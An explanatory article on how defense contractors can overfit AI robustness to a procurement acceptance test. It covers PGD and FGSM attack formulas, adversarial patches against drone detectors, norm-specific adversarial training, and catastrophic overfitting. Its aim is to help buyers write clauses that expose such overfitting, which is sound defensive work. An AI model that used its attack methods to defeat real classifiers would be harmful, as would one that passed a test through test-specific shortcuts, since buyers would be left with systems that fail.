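# How vendors overfit AI defenses to the robustness test in defense procurement, and how buyers can prevent it

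## What a robustness acceptance test specifies

An AI model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when someone tampers with its inputs to make it fail. Armed forces buy models to read drone footage, radar images and intercepted radio traffic, and an enemy has good reason to tamper with all three. A buyer can therefore write a contract that requires the model to pass a robustness acceptance test before the buyer takes it and pays. The contract specifies certain attacks, their strength and a pass mark.

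A contractor that trains a model against only the attacks in the contract can pass the test honestly and still deliver a system that a different attack defeats, because a model can learn to withstand those attacks without learning to withstand any others. This is overfitting to the test, a gain in performance on the specified test that does not carry over to attacks outside it. How much a contractor can overfit depends on what the test fixes in advance and how much of that the contractor knows.

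### Who writes the test, who runs it, and what a pass triggers

Since February 1, 2026, American defense buyers have used a rewritten quality-assurance part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* put it into force. Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the office responsible for the technical requirements prescribes the inspections and tests. The contracting officer puts the quality requirements into the solicitation (the invitation to bid) and the contract, so bidders can read them before building anything. Part 46 doesn't specify how detailed the requirements must be, and the detail matters a great deal for a robustness test.

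Contractors generally inspect and test a product, often in their own laboratories, before offering it to the government. The older codified text, *Subpart 46.1*, made the contractor responsible for every required test except those that the government reserved for itself. According to the Department of State's *DOS RFO Deviation Part 46*, the overhaul dropped that sentence only because the standard contract clauses, which remain unchanged, already covered it. The government can still reserve a test. The examples in Part 46 include ballistic tests of ammunition and simulated service tests, which suppliers ordinarily lack the equipment to run. An attack on an image classifier needs only a computer, so the government can't cite a lack of equipment as the reason to reserve a robustness test, and a buyer who wants to run the attack should write that into the contract. The government relies on the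 contractor even more for commercial products, because it must use the seller's existing quality system before delivery unless market custom includes inspection during production.

Neural networks also fit Part 46's category of "complex" items rather well. These items have quality characteristics "not wholly visible in the end item", and the buyer has to establish conformity step by step, during production as well as at the end. Nobody can see robustness by looking at a network's weights (the numbers that training sets). Testing the model only once, at delivery, treats it as a simpler kind of product.

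A pass leads to acceptance, when the government assumes ownership. An official signs a receiving report, typically the Pentagon's DD Form 250. Payment ordinarily follows, and the buyer's remedies narrow. Under the codified *Subpart 46.5*, acceptance acknowledges that the goods meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements, which is a narrower finding than that they will work in a war. For autonomous weapons under its oversight, a separate Pentagon office evaluates testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) quotes this from a 2023 directive. The same chapter describes the Air Force's ordinary testing as driven by requirements, and says it can reveal an attack's effect if performance drops below the required range. The test won't show that drop for an attack that was neither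 written into the requirements nor run during the test.

### Adversarial examples, and a Jeep in the desert

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. The alterations are often too faint for a person to notice, and the model may give its wrong answer with high confidence (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*). The attacker usually calculates the alteration. A network's output depends smoothly on its input, so an attacker with a copy of the network can compute, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it pushes the answer further from the truth.

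*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US military by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, tested adversarial patches, which are colorful patterns computed to confuse detection models. The researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around an area of high desert while a drone filmed it from altitudes of up to 400 feet. They ran three detection models on the footage, each trained on a different set of pictures, and designed the patches assuming an enemy with complete knowledge of the models. When they pasted the patches into the images digitally, detection of the Jeep fell to nearly zero in all three models. Printed patches were much less effective. At around 100 feet they could make a model detect the Jeep as two separate objects, but above that the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

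RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic work implies. It estimated that even if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, the model would still correctly identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This is a fair warning against panic, though the study tried only a few combinations of model and attack. The study also shows how much digital results can differ from physical ones, which matters because contract tests on stored images are digital.

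### Measuring how much the attacker may change

A test needs a limit on the attacker, since anyone can defeat a classifier by painting the whole picture black. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the largest change to an input that the test allows. Engineers measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that turns many small changes into one number, and three norms are common.

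- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- L2 is straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L0 is the number of pixel values that changed, by however much (strictly a count and not a norm).

Take a scrap of image with four gray pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255.

| Change to the four pixels | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +3, −4, 0, 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
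| +8, +8, −8, +8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| +200, 0, 0, 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 |

An L∞ budget of 8 allows the first two changes but not the third. An L0 budget of 1 allows only the third, which resembles a sticker because it alters a small part of the picture by a lot. The choice of norm therefore determines which kind of attack the test covers, and a model trained against attacks under one norm often stays weak against attacks under another.

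### A clause to work with

The following contract clause is an invention, kept simple enough to reason about:

> The contractor shall deliver a classifier of drone images. The classifier shall correctly label at least 60% of 2,000 test images under a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

This example assumes that the attacker has full access to the model's weights, and that the attack starts from a random point within the budget and moves 2/255 per step. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each color value in an image by up to eight brightness levels out of 255, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all of the values at once, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

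PGD works by repeated small pushes. The attacker needs the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its true label, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign (up or down) and moves each value in that direction by the step size $\alpha$, here 2/255. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ pulls back any value that is more than 8/255 from the original or outside the valid brightness range. After 20 steps, the tester checks the model's label for the image.

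The model's robust accuracy under that attack and budget is the share of test images it still classifies correctly. The clause requires 1,200 out of 2,000. An image counts as correct if 20 steps of PGD find no change that makes the model misclassify it. Such a change may still exist, so the score is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst change within the budget.

### Adversarial training

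The standard way to raise this score is adversarial training, which means attacking the training images and teaching the model to label them correctly anyway. In the radar half of the RAND study, for example, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and name military vehicles in radar images. It scored 57% on a measure that combines the two tasks. When they simulated a small metal reflector on the center of each vehicle, the score fell to 32%. After they retrained the model for vehicles with a reflector in the center, the score rose to 56%. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a whole scene.

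For image classifiers the general recipe is a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds to the image $x$. The condition under "max" limits that change to the budget ε, measured by the L∞ norm. $L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$ is the loss on the altered image, and the maximum means that the attacker chooses the change that makes this loss largest. $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}$ averages the result over images and labels from a data source $D$. The outer minimum means that the contractor chooses the weights θ that make the average worst-case loss as small as possible.

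Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the contractor approximates it with an attack, usually PGD with a few steps. The contractor can therefore copy nearly everything in the acceptance clause into the training formula: the norm under the "max", the budget as ε, the named attack as the approximation of the maximum, and pictures like the test images as $D$.

### Five things the contractor may know

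A buyer can disclose some parts of a test and withhold others, so it helps to distinguish them. The threat model defines what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The table lists the amount of change allowed, called the budget, on a separate line because a contractor can overfit to that number alone.

| What the contractor may know | In the invented clause | Overfitting to it alone |
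| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Small changes to any pixel; attacker holds the weights | The model resists faint noise, but its training never included a sticker |
| Attack algorithm and settings | PGD, 20 steps of 2/255, random start | PGD fails to find harmful changes that lie within the budget |
| Budget | 8/255 | Accuracy holds up to 8/255 and drops sharply just beyond it |
| Test images | The 2,000 pictures | The model resists attacks on these pictures and not on new ones |
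| Pass mark | 60% | The contractor stops improving at 60%, or submits whichever version happened to reach it |

The first row includes what the attacker knows, which is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues measured how this knowledge affects an attack on a small classifier of everyday pictures, using a one-step relative of PGD. Without an attack, the model was right 73% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had the weights, 10% when the attacker knew the training data and the network's design but not the weights, and 18% when the attacker knew none of these. The researchers caution that other models may behave differently. This model also had no defense, so a buyer should not assume that the gap between an informed and an uninformed attacker would be this small for a defended model.

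Contractors need to know the pass mark, but a model can reach it by chance because the test uses a sample of 2,000 images. If a model's true robust accuracy under the named attack is 59%, it will score 60% or better on about 19 of every 100 random samples of that size. A contractor that tries several such models on its own rehearsal set can pick one that scored well by chance without realizing it.

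### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The buyer of the drone classifier wants a model that works when an enemy interferes. The clause instead measures how well the model handles images in which every pixel can be altered. Zhang and colleagues consider such changes impractical in the physical world, because an enemy is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. Still, the test is inexpensive to run, anyone can repeat it, and it yields a number that two parties can put in a contract. It may even be informative at first. If the buyer ran the PGD test, unannounced, on models from five vendors that had never heard of it, a high score would be some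 evidence of general robustness, because general robustness would be one of the few ways to get it.

Once payment depends on the score, each vendor looks for the easiest way to get 1,200 images right. Some of these ways make the model more robust only to the attack used in the test, so the buyer can conclude much less from a 60% score than before.

### Neither ordinary overfitting nor fraud

Machine-learning engineers already use "overfitting" for a different failure, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training data and does worse on new data from the same source. Testing on new images reveals that failure, but a model overfitted to the named attack will pass again on 2,000 new drone pictures if the buyer runs the same 20 steps of PGD. The buyer has to change the attack to see the weakness. The two failures overlap only where the contractor has the test images and trains on them.

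A contractor falsifies results when it reports scores it never obtained or delivers a different model from the one it tested. A buyer who reruns the test on the delivered product has a good chance of catching falsification, but an overfitted product will pass again. The overfitted product may not even count as defective. For warranty purposes, the Department of Defense defines a defect as a condition that does not comply with the contract's requirements, and a model that labels 1,200 of the 2,000 images correctly under the named attack meets this contract's requirements.

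## Training against the named perturbation type and budget

The invented clause lets an attacker change every color value in a drone image by up to 8/255. Suppose an enemy instead puts a printed pattern on a truck, and the pattern fills a 16-by-16-pixel square of the image. That square holds 768 of the image's 150,528 color values. Even if each of those values changes by the full brightness range, the changes add up to only about a sixth of the total the clause permits. The test still excludes the pattern because individual values change by far more than 8/255.

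Training within the clause's limits might still help against such a pattern. Researchers have tested this mostly on small images, where the training often helps little and sometimes hurts.

### A digit reader that resists one kind of change

The best-known case is a network that Aleksander Madry's laboratory at MIT trained to read MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit is a grid of 28 by 28 gray pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The laboratory used adversarial training with PGD and an L∞ budget of 0.3, so the attack could change each pixel's brightness by up to 30% of the full range. This is far larger than 8/255, but people can still read a digit through that much noise.

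In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked this network and five other classifiers under three norms. For each norm, they ran many attacks and kept the most damaging result for each image.

| Classifier | No attack | L∞ budget 0.3 | L2 budget 1.5 | L0 budget 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
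| Madry network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Network that rounds pixels to black or white | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbor | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Nearest neighbor gives an image the label of the most similar training image. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") is the group's own design. It learns to generate each digit, then picks the digit whose generator best accounts for the image. Binary ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white.

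Adversarial training raised accuracy under the L∞ attacks from 0% for the undefended network to 88% for the Madry network. Under L2 attacks, the Madry network scored 35%, which was better than the undefended network but not better than nearest neighbor, a method that uses no adversarial training. Under L0 attacks, which can change up to 12 of the 784 pixels, the Madry network scored 0% and the undefended network scored 19%. Changing four pixels was enough to fool the Madry network on half of the images, compared with nine pixels for the undefended network.

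The Madry network withstands most L∞ attacks that move all 784 pixels by 0.3, a change of 8.4 when measured in L2. A much smaller L2 change of 1.4, concentrated on fewer pixels, fooled it on half of the images. The network had learned to resist changes spread thinly across the image, the only kind it was trained on.

Schott and colleagues describe the network as overfitted to L∞. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call this somewhat unfair, because the network does what it was trained to do. A contractor could make the same argument, but the buyer would still have a classifier that can be defeated by changing a few pixels.

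A public contest much like an acceptance test had already shown the problem. The Madry laboratory invited people to attack its network, provided they changed no pixel by more than 0.3. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped that limit and instead kept the L1 size of the change small, which is the sum of the sizes of all the individual changes. They generated the altered images using three undefended networks, then tested them on the Madry network.

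At one setting, 99.6% of these images fooled the network, with an average L1 size of 58. PGD needed an average L1 size of 270 to reach a similar rate. Sharma and Chen judged their images only slightly distorted to the eye, even though some pixels had changed by almost the whole brightness range. That judgment deserves some caution because the examples they printed came from a milder setting that fooled the network 40% of the time.

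### A rounding trick that would pass

The network that rounds, in the third row of the table, had no adversarial training. It still scored 64% under the L∞ attacks, which would meet a 60% pass mark.

Almost every MNIST pixel is fully black or fully white. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, but rounding restores both to their original values. Only gray pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the halfway point, and most of those lie along the edges of the pen strokes. Rounding the pixels before they reach the network therefore removes most of the attack's changes.

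Rounding can make the network more vulnerable to an attacker who may change a few pixels by a lot. The attacker only needs to push a black pixel to 0.5, and rounding then makes it fully white. This helps explain why the network scored 3% under L2 attacks, below the undefended network's 8%.

The Madry network arrived at much the same trick through training. When Tramèr and Boneh inspected its first layer, they found that nearly all the filters had very small weights. Three had a single large weight each, and these took one of two forms:

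$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x - 0.3)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x - 0.7))$$

Here $x$ is a pixel's brightness and α is a positive constant. ReLU outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The first filter outputs zero until the pixel is brighter than 0.3, and the second until it is brighter than 0.7. An attacker who can change a pixel's brightness by at most 0.3 therefore can't switch either filter on at a black pixel or off at a white one.

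The budget of the test, 0.3, had thus become a constant in the network's weights, along with its mirror image, 0.7. A pixel that goes from black to white crosses both thresholds, and the large filters then drown out the signal from the small ones. (The same filters leave gradient attacks under L1 and L2 with almost nothing to follow, so those attacks miss much of the weakness.)

Drone photographs are full of intermediate grays, so this particular shortcut wouldn't work on them. MNIST is an extreme case, but it is useful because the shortcut is simple enough to see in the network's weights, which is rarely possible in a larger network.

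### One budget picks one winner

At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the Madry network beats Binary ABS by 88% to 77%. Schott and colleagues attribute this lead to the choice of budget, because the Madry laboratory had optimized its network for exactly 0.3. They write that a budget of 0.35 would strongly favor Binary ABS.

The reported size of change at which accuracy falls to 50% is 0.34 for the Madry network and 0.44 for Binary ABS. The Madry network's accuracy therefore fell from 88% to about 50% as the budget grew by 0.04.

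Binary ABS may look better here than it should. Most strong attacks need gradients, and the ABS design prevents an attacker from computing them directly, which Schott and colleagues admit could be an unfair advantage. They estimated the gradients numerically and wrote an attack specifically for ABS. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) later pointed out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the group had not restarted its attacks from several random points, a step that usually makes attacks stronger. Better attacks on Binary ABS could change the ranking at 0.35, but they would not change the Madry network's steep drop just past 0.3.

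Suppose a buyer wants a digit reader and writes a clause with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and a pass mark of 80%. The Madry network passes and Binary ABS fails. An enemy isn't bound by that budget, and can defeat the accepted product on half of the images with a perturbation 0.04 larger. If the buyer had written 0.35, the Madry network would have failed. No battlefield condition justifies choosing 0.3 over 0.35, so which product the buyer gets depends on an arbitrary choice in the clause.

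Writing a much larger budget into the clause doesn't reliably fix the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the Madry network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and attacked each version with the PGD settings used in its training.

| L∞ budget in training and test | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
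| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 1,135 are ones, so a network that calls every image a one scores 11.35%. Training had collapsed completely. At budgets of 0.5 and above, no classifier can do better than guessing, because an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray. At 0.4 the task is still possible in principle, since Binary ABS still classified half of the images correctly at 0.44, so the collapse there was a failure of this training recipe.

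Video classifiers show a milder version of the same problem. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, trained networks to recognize human actions in short clips, using L∞ budgets of 4, 8 and 12. Training at 12 instead of 8 lowered accuracy both with and without an attack. Training at 4 raised accuracy on unaltered clips and against attacks of size 4. They concluded that training should use the test budget when it is known. A contractor who reads 8/255 in a solicitation will follow this sensible engineering advice and train at 8/255.

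A better clause would cover a range of budgets. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose scoring a model on its whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. Once a tester has those distances for 2,000 images, the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds it. The only added expense is computing time. Their most thorough version makes 12,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image, compared with about 40 for the clause's 20 steps of PGD.

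They applied the method to 30 published defenses and compared the rankings with those at the single budgets that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses as its reference. Twenty of the defenses classify small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the other ten classify larger photographs from ImageNet. When the budget changed, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet defenses moved at least two places under L∞.

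A reversal like the one between the Madry network and Binary ABS is possible among newer models, but it seems to be uncommon under L∞. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of defenses whose L∞ curves crossed above the reference budget, so most of the L∞ reshuffling must occur at smaller budgets. For the drone classifier, a buyer could require 60% accuracy at 8/255 and a lower figure at 12/255, which would at least expose a model whose accuracy drops sharply just past the named budget.

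### When resisting one change means yielding to another

The Madry network's weakness under other norms could simply be a gap in its training, which more training would fill. Tramèr and Boneh show that in some settings no amount of training can fill it. Their proof uses an artificial classification task in which an "image" is a list of numbers and the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

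$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The number $x_0$ is a strong feature, since it usually equals the label. The others are weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only slightly on the label's side of zero. Any one of them gives very little information about the label, but all of them combined give a lot.

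For example, suppose $p_0$ is 95%, $d$ is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. A single weak feature has the right sign about 50.8% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 averages 200 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 2η, which moves their average sum from 200 on the correct side to 200 on the wrong side. The same attacker can move the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, by only 0.04. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can use the whole budget to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. Using that budget on the weak features instead would shift their sum, which averages 200, by only 2.

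| Rule for guessing the label | No attack | L∞ budget 0.04 | L1 budget 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

One might hope for a cleverer rule that combines both sources and survives both attacks. Theorem 1 rules it out. Write $R_\infty(f)$ for the error rate of a classifier $f$ under the worst L∞ attack with budget 2η, and $R_1(f)$ for its error rate under the worst L1 attack with budget 2. Then for every classifier $f$,

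$$\frac{R_\infty(f) + R_1(f)}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that always outputs +1 also has an average error of one half, so no classifier does better than that.

The proof compares two altered examples. In the first, the true label is +1 and the L∞ attacker flips the weak features, so the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. In the second, the true label is −1 and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature, which produces the same pattern. The two altered examples come from exactly the same distribution but have opposite labels, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

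In symbols, let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that $f$ answers +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Let $p_{-+}$ be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. The accuracies under these two attacks are

$$A_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}\right), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}\right)$$

and they add up to 1 whatever $f$ is. These are two particular attacks within the budgets. The worst attacks can only do more damage, so the two error rates add up to at least 1 and their average is at least one half.

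Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair of attack types "mutually exclusive perturbations." They prove a nearly identical result for L∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts of the image.

The theorem applies to this artificial data and proves nothing about photographs. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data, but they hypothesize that real networks rely on superficial patterns with some of the same properties. The result also depends on the budgets. If the L1 budget is below 1, the attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, and the rule that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy under both attacks. For a buyer, the theorem suggests that a contractor who fails to deliver robustness to two kinds of attack at once isn't necessarily incompetent.

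### The price of training against several types

The conflict is only partial on real photographs, where Tramèr and Boneh measured it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ noise with a budget of 4/255, against L1 changes, or against both. To train against both, they ran both attacks on each training image and kept the more damaging result.

The network trained only against L∞ noise scored 71.0% under L∞ attacks. When the attacker could choose L∞ or L1 for each image, its accuracy fell to 16.4%. The network trained against both scored 65.7% under L∞ attacks and 61.1% when the attacker could choose. If defending against one type did not conflict at all with defending against the other, that 61.1% could have been as high as 66.2%, the score under L1 attacks of the network trained only against L1.

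In most of their experiments, training one network against several perturbation types added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with networks trained against only one. The computation required also grows in proportion to the number of types, because the contractor must run every attack on every training image. Results were much worse on MNIST, where a single network reached only 52% accuracy against L∞, L1 and L2 together, partly because training again produced threshold filters.

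Losing 5 points to gain 45 is worthwhile for anyone who expects an enemy to vary its attacks. But an L∞-only clause measures only the loss, so a contractor gets no credit for the gain.

Rotation matters more for a drone's camera than for most cameras. The accuracy of the model trained only against L∞ noise fell from 71.0% to 8.7% when the attacker could choose between L∞ noise and turning or shifting the picture (up to 30 degrees or 3 pixels). Training against both raised accuracy to 65.7%, but it dropped to 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a smaller rotation with weaker noise. A buyer whose contract lists several attack types but only requires testing them one at a time would miss that drop.

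Maini and colleagues reduced the computation required with a method called multi steepest descent (MSD). MSD runs a single attack that tries a move in each norm at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most, whereas ordinary training runs a separate attack for each norm. Their CIFAR-10 results use an L∞ budget of 0.03, close to the 8/255 in the invented clause.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Attacker may use any of the three |
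| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three, with MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

In this experiment, the broad training lowered accuracy by 2.7 points under L∞ attacks and by about 2 points on unaltered images, but it tripled accuracy against an attacker who could pick the norm. The L2 specialist was more accurate than the L∞ specialist both against that attacker and on unaltered images. A buyer who could name only one norm would have done better with L2 here, though the experiment covers only one dataset and network design.

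### Larger photographs and newer models

The trade-off still appears in work from 2026. Because of it, *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) does not rely on one set of weights to handle every norm. Zhang and Wang trained one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks, then searched for a path of intermediate weights between them. Networks near each end of the path were strongest against the norm used at that end. Zhang and Wang picked four specialists from the path, one for unaltered images and one for each of three norms, and built them into a few layers of a single model, with routers that choose a specialist for each image.

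The routers are a new target, since an attacker can alter an image so that it goes to the wrong specialist. Zhang and Wang therefore accepted only specialists that are reasonably robust under all three norms.

A small vision transformer using the design labeled 73.58% of unaltered images correctly on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and 39.65% against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. Two earlier methods, one of them MSD, reached 37.52% and 35.84% against the same attacks. Progress on this measure is real but slow, although a larger network might do better.

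These combined scores depend on the budgets as much as single-norm scores do. According to *S2O* (2026), a model's combined accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under the norm it handles worst, so the most generous budget in the set can determine the result. *S2O* uses two sets of budgets on CIFAR-10, one with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and the other with 8/255. A buyer learns very little from a combined score if the contractor doesn't state the budgets.

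Naming all three norms in the drone clause would catch a weakness like the Madry network's, but the buyer would have to lower the pass mark. At 60%, the clause would reject all three models that Zhang and Wang compared on ImageNet-100, even though Zhang and Wang used an L∞ budget of 4/255, half of what the clause allows. The right pass mark for aerial images could be higher or lower. A vehicle seen from altitude may cover only a few dozen pixels, and a detection model has to find it as well as name it. The buyer would need to train a few models on its own imagery, measure how far accuracy falls from one norm to the next, and base the pass mark on the results.

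## Training against the named attack algorithm

Even after the buyer has settled the norm and the budget, the clause must name a method of searching for harmful changes. A drone image can be changed in far more ways than any computer could try, so each attack tries only a few, and different attacks try different ones. A model can pass because the named attack misses a harmful change that another attack would find.

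### Why every score is an upper bound

Write $S$ for the set of all changes within the budget and $A(x)$ for the change that attack $A$ finds for image $x$. Then

$$\Pr\left[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{for every } \delta\in S\right] \;\le\; \Pr\left[f(x+A(x))=y\right]$$

The left side is the model's true robust accuracy and the right side is its test score. If the model classifies an image correctly under every change in $S$, it also does so under the one that $A$ tried, so the test score can't be lower than the true robust accuracy. If the tester runs several attacks and counts an image as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under all of them, the score moves down toward the true value but never below it.

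For very small networks, a solver can compute the left side exactly. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) did this for an MNIST digit classifier trained with PGD, using an L∞ budget of 0.1. The classifier scored 97.66% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random starts, and its true robust accuracy was 96.7%, so PGD overstated it by only about one point. But the solver couldn't handle a budget of 0.3, or networks trained on anything larger than MNIST, so nobody can compute how much the score overstates a drone classifier's robust accuracy.

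### How a model learns to beat a one-step attack

The gap can be much larger than one point when the attack is weak. The best-studied weak attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes a single jump of the full budget:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\right)$$

If the loss rises in a straight line across the whole budget, FGSM's single step finds the worst possible change. FGSM training is also faster. In one comparison by Wong and colleagues, training a CIFAR-10 network took about 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 minutes with seven-step PGD, so a contractor has a legitimate reason to prefer FGSM. But the FGSM-trained network correctly labeled 85.18% of unaltered images and 0.00% of images altered by PGD within the same budget of 8/255. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

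Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse as it happened. Besides accuracy, they tracked what they call gradient alignment, the average of

$$\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\right)$$

where η is random noise within the budget. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way at the image and at points around it. A value near 0 means that the two gradients are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image gives little information about the loss nearby.

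| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For about the first 23 epochs (passes through the training images), FGSM finds harmful changes to the images. The loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, and PGD raises it at most 5% higher than FGSM does. Then, within a single epoch, the loss becomes sharply curved. FGSM now produces images that the model labels correctly, so the model no longer trains on harmful changes. The model's FGSM score doubles, so it looks more robust to a contractor who tracks only that score.

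Suppose that as a single pixel gets brighter, the loss rises until the change reaches 4/255 and then falls, so that at 8/255 the model is right again. FGSM measures the upward slope at zero, jumps the full 8/255 and lands beyond the peak. PGD moves 2/255 at a time and stays near the peak. Measurements by Wong and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. The changes PGD found on a collapsed network tended to lie between zero and the maximum allowed change, while those on a sound network tended to lie near the maximum.

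Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a tiny network with only four filters, where they could look for the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified faint noise. When they set it to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find such a filter in deep networks, so a buyer inspecting the weights of a full-size classifier probably wouldn't either.

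Testing on new images doesn't reveal the problem. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images, and describes the failure as overfitting to the weaker attack. The same collapse occurred in training with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the model's answer changes and moves the image there.

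### A remedy that depends on the settings

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training can work if each attack starts from a random point within the budget. Their network scored 46.06% under PGD when trained with a step of 10/255, not far below the 50.69% they got from seven-step PGD training, but it scored 0.00% when trained with a step of 16/255.

They suspected that random starts help by showing the network more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the variety from PGD training, forcing every color value to change by exactly the full budget. This didn't lower accuracy, which was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average change smaller, and the straight-line estimate is more accurate over a shorter distance.

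In their experiments, the remedy worked up to a budget of 9/255 and gave 0% at 10/255. The drone clause sets 8/255, which is uncomfortably close to the budget where the remedy failed. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger budgets. Collapse isn't inevitable, since plain FGSM training on the larger ImageNet photographs survived budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

An acceptance test misses catastrophic overfitting only when its attack is as weak as the one used in training. A contract clause that requires testing with 20-step PGD would catch a complete collapse in robustness, and a careful contractor would catch it much earlier. Wong and colleagues detected it by running a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of images after each epoch.

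### Label leaking

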